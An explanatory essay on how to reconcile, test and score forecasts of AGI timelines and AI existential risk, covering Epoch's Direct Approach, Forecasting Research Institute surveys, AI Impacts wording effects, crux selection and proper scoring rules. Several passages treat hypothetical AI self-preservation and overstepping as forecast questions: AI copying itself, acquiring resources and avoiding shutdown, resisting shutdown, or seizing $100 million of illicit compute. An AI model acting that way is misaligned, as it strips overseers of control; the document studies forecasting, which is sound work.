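The same people appear to have given two very different forecasts with the Direct Approach, and the way the model works helps explain why. Convergence Analysis describes it as a guessing game in which a judge reads scientific text and has to say whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The better the language model, the more text the judge needs before she is 90% sure. Epoch assumes that a language model is as good at science as a scientist once the judge would need more text than a typical paper contains.

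Epoch then estimates how much computing power it would take to train such a language model. Researchers at DeepMind had trained over 400 language models and found a regular relation between computing power and performance. Epoch extends that relation to much larger models to estimate how much text an ideal judge would need. Human judges need more than an ideal one, so Epoch multiplies by a "slowdown factor". If an ideal judge needs 25 pages and the factor is 10, a human needs 250. Epoch isn't sure of the factor, or of how much text should count as a pass, so it gives each a range and gets a range of computing requirements. It lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs have already met without producing transformative AI. Finally, it projects spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate how likely developers are to meet the requirement by each year.

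The tournament included questions close to three of the model's inputs: current spending on the largest training runs, the growth of that spending, and the yearly improvement in algorithms. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced Epoch's values with the tournament's. Epoch had extrapolated past trends and expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6% to 11%, and the experts' 6% to 20%. Both groups also expected slower progress in algorithms. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's values, 2065 with the superforecasters' and 2052 with the experts'.

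The institute had also asked the forecasters directly about 2070 in the survey at the end of the tournament. For that question, it defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy's yearly output exceed its previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar's results for 2070 were as follows.

| Probability by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI: model with Epoch's inputs | 76% | 76% |
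| Transformative AI: model with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| AGI: direct answer | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI: direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

One passage in Hadshar's post gives the model's figures as 35% and 46%, but the post's summary and tables give 53% and 65%. When Hadshar used only the forecasts of people who answered the final survey, the model gave about 54% for superforecasters and 64% for experts, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different people.

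The 53% is a model probability. The superforecasters supplied three of the model's inputs, and Epoch supplied the rest, including an estimate of the computing power that transformative AI would need, so the superforecasters didn't have to believe the result. The 3.75% is the median of the superforecasters' own credences, and it concerns economic growth, which the Direct Approach doesn't forecast.

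The two answers limit how much a superforecaster can trust the model. If she thinks transformative AI by 2070 is impossible unless the model is sound, her credence in it equals her trust in the model multiplied by 53%, so a credence of 3.75% implies trust of about 7%. If she thinks it could also happen with the model wrong, her trust must be lower. The same calculation limits an expert's trust to about 25%. These limits are rough because they treat medians as one person's views and assume the model's event is the same as 15% growth. With the direct answers on AGI, the limits rise to about 25% for superforecasters and 38% for experts.

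She could have good reasons for trusting it so little. The relation between computing power and performance might stop holding well before the sizes Epoch needs. A system that writes convincing papers might also be unable to run the experiments they describe.

Presenting the 53% as what superforecasters believe creates a contradiction, since nobody can consistently assign both 53% and 3.75% to the same event. A superforecaster who accepted Epoch's equations and its other inputs would face the same problem, and would have to revise either her forecasts of spending and algorithms or her 3.75%. Hadshar thinks the forecasters would very likely reject the model's assumptions.

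In the table, replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the probability by 23 points, and asking them directly about AGI instead of using the model lowers it by another 40. The remaining drop of about 9 points comes from asking about economic growth instead of AGI. For the experts, the three drops are 11, 40 and 9 points. The largest drop comes when the forecasters stop using Epoch's model, though some of it may arise because AI that replaces all labour is a harder target than AI that writes good science. More debate about spending would probably have left most of the disagreement in place.

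### Removing a condition

Once a reader knows what each forecast claims, she can try to put them on the same terms. To remove a condition C from a forecast of A, she needs the probability of C and a forecast for the case where C fails:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

The AI Futures Project's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 assumes that no government slows AI down. A reader might think this assumption has a 70% chance of holding, and that the probability of an Automated Coder by that date is 30% otherwise. Her unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. Another reader could reasonably choose other numbers, but they would be disagreeing about whether governments will slow AI down and by how much, which is easier to argue about than the 70% alone.

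Converting the conditional forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel into unconditional ones takes less guesswork. The panel can't accept by 2050 that AGI exists without accepting it before 2100, so the second half of the formula is zero. An 80% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050 therefore give a 40% chance by 2050. Likewise, the conditional 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%, and the 75% chance by 2065 becomes 60%. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057, several years after the headline date of 2050.

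These results are only approximate because the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. Three imaginary panelists show why.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Panelist B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Panelist C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the panelists' median chance of AGI by 2050 is actually 28.5%. The product is wrong because it combines B's 80% with C's 50%. With the same two medians but different individual answers, the true median could be above 40%, but not above 50%, because no panelist's chance of AGI by 2050 can exceed that panelist's chance of it given that AGI arrives before 2100. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two numbers before taking the median.

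The result is still a forecast of the panel's agreement. To turn it into a forecast of AGI, a reader has to estimate how often the panel would be wrong. She might think there is a 95% chance that most panelists would recognise AGI before 2100 if it arrived by then, and a 2% chance that they would announce it mistakenly if it didn't. An 80% chance of agreement would then correspond to about an 84% chance of AGI. The correction is small because she trusts the panel, but it could be large for "rapid progress", a much vaguer event.

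### Comparing forecasts of different events

Sometimes no conversion is available because the events differ too much. Logic can still show that two forecasts conflict. If A can't happen without B, then A can't be more probable than B:

if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

Answers in the tournament's final survey broke this rule. The superforecasters gave transformative AI, defined as growth above 15%, a 3.75% chance by 2070, but they gave growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second event can't be less likely. The experts' answers were further apart, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, taking medians can't have caused this, because when every individual gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the median for the later date is at least as high too.

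The experts who took the final survey had already answered the question about 2100 during the tournament. Their median was 16.9% then and 10% in the final survey, which suggests that a gap of a few points between two forecasts of this kind doesn't mean much.

The rule can also show that two forecasts are compatible when they seem to conflict. The AI Futures Project gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, while the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The institute's definition of AGI covers software engineering along with every other mainly non-physical occupation. AGI in this sense more or less implies an Automated Coder, but an Automated Coder might be useless at law or medicine. The panel's answers therefore imply only that an Automated Coder has at least about a 20% chance by 2039, which is consistent with 70%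 by 2030. Two forecasts would conflict if one gave AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and the other gave an Automated Coder a 30% chance by the same date.

"More or less" needs some care. The institute's definition allows a system to fail on 10% of an occupation's tasks and to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so a company might have AGI and still prefer its engineers. If such an exception has a 5% chance, the minimum for an Automated Coder by 2039 falls from 20% to 15%. In general,

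P(B) ≥ P(A) − P(A without B).

The superforecasters gave a 13% probability to AGI by 2070 and only 3.75% to growth above 15%. By the same inequality, anyone with both credences must give at least 9.25% to a world in which AI can fully replace human labour, or has changed things as profoundly, but the economy has never grown by more than 15% in a year. Many economists might find that plausible, but someone who expects AGI to cause explosive growth can see that this is where she disagrees with the superforecasters.

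80,000 Hours observes that Metaculus's definition of AGI is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. It requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, but doesn't require a system to work independently on long tasks or to have new scientific insights. A system could do every office job but fail the Metaculus tests because it can't handle objects, or it could pass them and still be unable to do most office jobs. A Metaculus forecast and the panel's 2050 forecast can therefore differ by any number of years without contradicting each other.

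### How wording moves the answers

The largest known violation of the rule comes from AI Impacts' surveys. An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Yet in every round, respondents have predicted that machines will be able to do all occupations decades later than all tasks. The dates below are those by which respondents gave each a 50% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the first three rounds, and Portfolio reports the newest.

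| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but this doesn't mean that respondents have become more consistent. The date for occupations was about 2.7 times as far away as the date for tasks in 2016, and about four times as far away in 2024.

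The questions differed in more than one word. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts had respondents think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured a robot surgeon may well give a later date than somebody considering "tasks" in the abstract. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, which should also make tasks look earlier, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If respondents in 2023 really thought that occupations had a 20% chance by 2047 and tasks had a 50% chance, the instruction could account for the difference only if they also thought a disruption was 60% likely within those 24 years, even assuming that a disruption would rule out automation altogether.

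AI Impacts has also tested how the form of the question affects forecasts. It asked half of its respondents in which year a milestone would reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023, respondents given probabilities forecast a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while those given years forecast the same chance within 34 years. AI Impacts assigned respondents at random and asked both groups about the same event, so the form of the question alone seems to have doubled the forecast time. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

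Other question formats cause similar problems. After the 2022 tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. The difference was more extreme when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction by 2100 in a 2023 survey. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the median was 5% when respondents answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds. The form with odds also gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and these may have affected the answers as much as the odds did. One of the institute's researchers replied that the problem is with measuring very low probabilities,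 not with wording in general. If so, it should affect forecasts of AGI by 2050 much less than forecasts of extinction.

The same critic suspected that the institute's three descriptions of progress had pushed its panel towards optimism, because even in the "slow" one, AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. The researcher answered that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither point establishes how large the effect was, and to measure it the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different description of slow progress, much as AI Impacts randomly split its respondents between questions with fixed years and questions with fixed probabilities.

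One response is to publish a wide range instead of a date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 survey answers about tasks and occupations and suggests reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is less misleading than giving 2047 alone. However, part of the range comes from two question wordings that should have produced nearly the same answer, and a reader could easily mistake that part for uncertainty about AI.

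Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps its main questions nearly the same and much of the effect of wording should cancel out. The choice of format can't explain the shift towards earlier dates, because even the format that gave the longer wait in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with a combined answer of 37 years in 2022. A change in who replies could still explain the shift. For the newest round, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places it samples from.

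## Finding questions on which the models disagree

Even readers who understand two forecasts can't tell which is better until something happens that the two predicted differently. The main event being forecast usually happens too late to help. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify slow feedback on accuracy and a shortage of good proxies for long-run outcomes as problems in forecasting threats to human survival. Forecasts of AGI have the same problems.

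A good test question resolves within a few years. Both sides have to accept its wording and its judge in advance, because otherwise the loser can dispute whether the event happened. They also have to give the outcome different probabilities, because an outcome that both thought equally likely favours neither. If a simulation gives AI an 80% chance of passing a particular medical exam next year and a historian gives it 10%, a pass favours the simulation by 80 / 10 = 8 to 1, and a failure favours the historian by 90 / 20 = 4.5 to 1.

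A question about examinations can show who forecasts examinations better without helping to settle the argument about AGI. A crux is a question whose answer would change the forecasts of one or both sides on the main dispute. The most useful questions are cruxes whose answers the two sides also forecast differently, and these are rare.

One way to find questions on which models disagree is to compare their assumptions. Epoch and the superforecasters disagreed about how fast spending on the largest training runs would grow, and a year or two of accounts would show who was closer. But using the superforecasters' inputs in the Direct Approach closed less than a third of the gap between its forecast and theirs, so the accounts would resolve little of the disagreement. Forecasters who rely on judgement have no equations to inspect, so the only way to find out which questions their forecasts depend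 on is to ask them.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave it reason to think that discussion alone wouldn't be enough. Specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The two groups often agreed about the near future of AI (their forecasts for its first gold medal at the mathematics olympiad were only five years apart) but not about extinction.

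*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the institute ran in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

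The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing on a forum and holding one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each. Nearly all the questions would resolve by 2030.

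The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence even on the second change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. Each side could state the other's arguments in much the same terms as the other side used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) later examined the limits of such collaborations in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*.

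The table shows the median answers to five of the questions. "Risk" is the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, first if the event happens and then if it doesn't. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk: concerned | Risk: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
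| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| World output exceeds its previous record by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.10% |

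(The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always fit together.)

Compulsory testing would distinguish very well between the two groups, with a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 if it is introduced, but the median participant on each side wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. Bug-free code matters to the concerned group, but both groups expect it, so it would do little to distinguish between them. On explosive growth, the highest forecast among the sceptics (11.2%) was below the lowest in the concerned group (15%). But nobody will know the answer for decades, and participants disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely (ten of the 22), make it less likely (eight) or have no effect (four).

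### The value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues needed a way to rank the questions, because a crux that would change someone's mind completely is of little use if it almost certainly won't happen. They give the example of a participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower the risk to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her answers are consistent, because

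0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If the average were lower than 25%, she would expect to become less worried, so she should lower her forecast now. Her small chance of a large fall (18.8 points) therefore balances her large chance of a small rise (4.7 points).

The value of information measures how much she expects to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms rather than percentage points, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their measure starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probabilities q and p:

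D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. D is then how much she should expect to lose by saying p when the right probability is q. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, the value of information is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

With logarithms to base 10, the example gives 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to her on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 5% of a perfect answer. The best question for the median concerned participant was worth about the same. For the median sceptic, the best question was worth nearly 10%, but sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

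A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect anything to raise it much. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, that possibility alone would bring the average of her possible future forecasts above 0.1%. An unlikely event could still raise her forecast a lot. The median sceptic would go to about 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, but gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so the question scored low.

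The two groups also found different questions informative. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group it was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which the median sceptic considered irrelevant. Participants probably found these questions informative because they thought that people whose reasoning they trusted would have good evidence for changing their minds. But a question that is resolved by the opinions of one side's experts is a bad test for the other side, which didn't trust those opinions already.

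### Whose probability for the crux?

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Their disagreement is J = D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are their probabilities of catastrophe, and

VOD = J now − [w × J if C + (1 − w) × J if not C].

A positive value means that the two people expect to converge, and a negative one means that they expect to move apart. They usually also disagree about w, the probability that the crux happens, so someone has to decide whose estimate to use.

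Rosenberg and colleagues compromise between two people's forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Their best crux overall was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They work through this question for a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

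| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake's odds on the finding are 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315 / 0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. With that weight, J falls by 5.35%, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48. They seem to have applied the 5.35% to the gap in points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7. By either calculation, the best shared crux that 22 people found in eight weeks would narrow the gap by about one point.

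Even that point depends on the compromise. The expected gap is 20.9 points using Blake's 15%, but 22.7 using Yael's 31.5%, the same as now. Yael can't expect her own forecast to fall on average, and Blake's hardly moves whatever happens, so by her estimate the question won't narrow the gap on average.

If any two people with consistent forecasts give a crux the same probability, they can't expect its answer to narrow their disagreement, whether they measure it in points or by J. Any expected convergence comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the crux is, and one of them must be wrong about that. The calculation can also make a question seem likely to widen a disagreement. A concerned participant at 30% and a sceptic at almost zero should expect the question about alignment researchers to widen their gap to about 33 points, but only because the compromise probability of the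 event is 5%, while the concerned participant's is 20%.

This is a way for the question-begging objection to return. Anyone who ranks questions with the sceptics' probabilities will prefer different ones from someone who uses the concerned group's, and the geometric mean is a number that neither side believes. Rosenberg and colleagues propose looking at "counterpart credences" as well, which combine one side's planned changes of mind with the other side's probability for the crux. Blake, for instance, should expect Yael to end up on average at

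0.15 × 30.5% + 0.85 × 19.4% = 21.1%,

although Yael expects to average 22.9%. Across the groups, the evaluator question ranks eighth for sceptics by their own probabilities but second by the concerned group's, and its median value to them is about 120 times as high. In effect, the concerned group thinks that the sceptics are in for a bigger surprise than they realise. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that differences like this are opportunities to bet.

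Counterpart credences show how much a ranking depends on whose probability is used, though not whose is right. A bad choice of w does limited damage, because w only helps to select questions. Once the evaluator has reported, the likelihood ratio uses the 15% and the 31.5% that Blake and Yael gave, with no need for a compromise between them. A bad w can still waste a test on an uninformative question or tilt the selection towards questions that one side prefers. Letting each side pick half the questions by its own calculation corrects the tilt.

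### Why good cruxes are hard to find

Part of the difficulty is that the two groups disagreed mostly about a later period. Both thought that AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Two such views could easily imply similar events before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also reasons that if any single question were likely to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

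People may also not know what would change their minds. The organisers asked about the pair of escalating disasters twice, with slightly more detailed rules the second time. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if the disasters happened. In the hour-long forecasts, the median was 17% if they happened and 23% if they didn't, so the disasters had changed from a sign of higher risk to a sign of lower risk. Concerned participants had also often said that AI policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much, but some later lowered them because governments were paying more attention to AI.

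Some apparent disagreements about what an event would mean may arise because participants interpret its description differently. If a question supposes that an AI resists being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory demonstration that meets the rules on a technicality. They might react the same way if they imagined the same event. Participants can also read a conditional question as asking either how much the event itself would change the risk or what they would think if they learned that it had happened. A safety law might reduce the risk, but news of it could suggest that something frightening had led to it. Most participants seem to have answered in the second sense, so their answers provide little evidence about whether a policy would help.

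With only eleven people in each group, the rankings are uncertain too. Counting both versions, the evaluator question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. However, it would increase the disagreement within a few pairs. Some concerned participants thought the finding would be reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

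### Two days without a disagreement

Another search, by people who disagree just as much about the long run, found even less. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the same month, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop that July, members of both groups spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The two groups then wrote up what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

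Both groups think AI might match or beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the standard tests cited in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both think that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can but faster and more cheaply, probably won't arrive before 2029.

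High test scores do little to favour either view, and neither does an AI's failure at a practical task such as making a booking, because both views accept that there is a gap between tests and real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI could excel at test problems in software engineering and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* assumes a smaller gap and treats some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

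The two views may still be testable before 2029, because a test needs only different probabilities, and the participants were searching for strongly held disagreements. "Possible" could mean 20% to one group and 70% to the other. Three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, and the group agreed "only barely" that it wouldn't come before 2029. Suppose one of them gives it a 35% chance of arriving before 2029, and Narayanan gives it 2%. Both can truthfully say "probably not". If it arrives, the evidence favours *AI 2027* by 35 / 2 = 17.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours *AI as Normal Technology* by 98 / 65, or about 1.5 to 1, which is weak enough that the *AI 2027* authors could reasonably keep most of their confidence.

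The two groups said they were working together on metrics that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives. Their essay doesn't specify any, but their disagreements suggest they could measure how long AI takes to become reliable at a job after mastering the corresponding test, or how much AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. A reader commenting on the essay asked the *AI 2027* team whether AI would still count as normal if by 2027 it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the new ideas. If both groups gave that outcome a probability and said what they would conclude from it, they would have the beginnings of a test.

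### Agreeing in advance what a result will mean

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) mainly recommends that second step, saying beforehand what one would conclude, and argues that without it evidence may never separate such views. The essay proposes that rival forecasters agree on a precursor, an observable event that must happen before the disputed one. For a new pandemic, this might be sustained transmission between humans. For an AI catastrophe, the essay suggests an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

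The two sides must also agree on which way the precursor would move their forecasts. Suppose a company releases an AI that discovers many unknown security holes in software. Someone who worries about losing control of AI may raise her estimate of the risk because abilities are advancing faster than safeguards. Someone else may lower his because he expects the scare to prompt regulators to act. If they settle the direction only after the event, each can claim that it supports what he or she already thought.

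Forecasts of a precursor can help separate the models even in years without a catastrophe. Suppose one model gives the precursor a 20% chance each year and another gives it 2%. If it happens in the first year, the evidence favours the first model by 10 to 1. The probability of five years without it is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% under the first model and 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% under the second, so five such years would favour the second by about 2.8 to 1. If the models forecast only the catastrophe, both might give it a low probability over the next five years, and five safe years would barely separate them.

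Finding a true precursor is hard, however. An AI could conceivably do great harm using computers it was authorized to use, and a worried forecaster who thinks so shouldn't accept the $100 million test as a necessary step. Forecasters who agree on the direction in which a result should move their forecasts may still end up further apart. If the evaluator found dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but the gap between them would grow from 22.7 points to 30.3. The precursor distinguishes the models because they give it different probabilities, and the agreed direction stops both sides from claiming that the same result supports them.

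It is better to write down the size of each change as well as its direction, and doing so also exposes mistakes. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 25%, gives a precursor a 20% chance, and says she would go up to 40% if it happened and stay at 25% if it didn't. Her average would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 25% = 28%, which contradicts the 25%. To keep both the 25% and the 40%, she has to come down to 21.25% if the precursor doesn't happen. Forecasters easily forget to lower their forecasts in this way, because a deadline that passes without incident doesn't make the news. If she has written down the 21.25%, her opponents can point out when she fails to lower hers.

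## Scoring forecasts once outcomes are known

Once two sides have agreed on their questions and recorded their probabilities, they still need a way to score the forecasts. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a scoring rule as a penalty that depends only on the forecaster's quoted probabilities and the outcomes, so the rule satisfies the prequential principle. A lower total penalty is better.

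### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic score = −log(probability given to what happened).

A forecaster who says 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Her logarithmic score, using base 2, is a penalty of 0.51 bits if the event happens and 1.74 bits if it doesn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

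It would be simpler to charge the plain gap between p and x, but that would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to pay 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says so, and only 0.3 if she says 100%. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her lowest penalty when she states what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects any other statement to cost her more. The Brier score is strictly proper. If she believes q and says p, she expects to pay

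q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Her choice of p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. On the logarithmic score, reporting p instead of q worsens the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q, p), which is also zero only when p = q. Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a rule that records only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

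You can calculate a Brier score without a view of what probability is. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² under any definition. The argument that the score is proper treated q as a belief, but a frequentist can read q as a share of cases. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster says p, the same algebra shows that her average Brier score is lowest when p is 70%.

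Forecasts of a date or a quantity need a different rule, and the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(s) is the forecast probability that an event happens by date s, and x(s) is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't,

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − x(s))² ds.

This is the Brier score for "by this date", added up over every date. Suppose two people forecast when AI will reach some milestone.

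| Probability by the end of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager forecaster | 50% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Cautious forecaster | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

If AI reaches the milestone during 2026, and the scorer checks once a year, the cautious forecaster's penalty is 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.21 years and the eager one's is 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78 years. Someone who had been certain of 2024 would get a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 years, which is how far off she was. The logarithmic score uses only the probability each forecaster gave to 2026 itself, which was 40% for the cautious one and 10% for the eager one.

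### Events that have not happened yet

AI hasn't reached most of the milestones that people forecast, and a scorer can't wait for all of them. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, deal with the same problem in forecasts of floods and strong winds. They treat all dates after the cut-off as a single outcome, "not yet".

Suppose it is the end of 2025 and AI still hasn't reached the milestone in the table. The cautious forecaster gave "not yet" a 60% chance and the eager one gave it 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of the cautious forecaster. For the CRPS, the scorer stops adding at the end of 2025, which gives 0.17 for the cautious forecaster and 0.74 for the eager one.

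It is a mistake to score only the events that have already happened, because this favours forecasters who expect events too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that eventually fail and two imaginary forecasters, Hannah and Penny, who both know part of what determines each failure date. Hannah forecasts the rest correctly, but Penny expects failures too soon. About 21% of the products fail within four months, and on those products alone Penny's CRPS is better, at 0.237 to Hannah's 0.315. When Taggart and colleagues scored all the products with a cut-off at six months, Hannah's score was better, at 0.232 to Penny's 0.275. Scoring AI forecasts only on the milestones that AI has already reached will create the same bias.

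Another way to adjust for the missing outcomes is to use the forecast being tested, but this is circular because each model's forecast then affects its own score. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, tried several scores of this kind on sets of five forecasts, one of which was correct by construction. Some of the scores ranked the correct forecast second, and in one test three of them ranked it last. The scores that Jonkers and colleagues propose make the same adjustment for every forecast, and they ranked the correct one first each time.

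No score can test what a forecast implies about the period after the cut-off. Jonkers and colleagues point out that following patients for two years can't establish their five-year risk. Likewise, two forecasts of AGI that agree up to the end of 2025 have equal scores on that date, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other a median of 2100.

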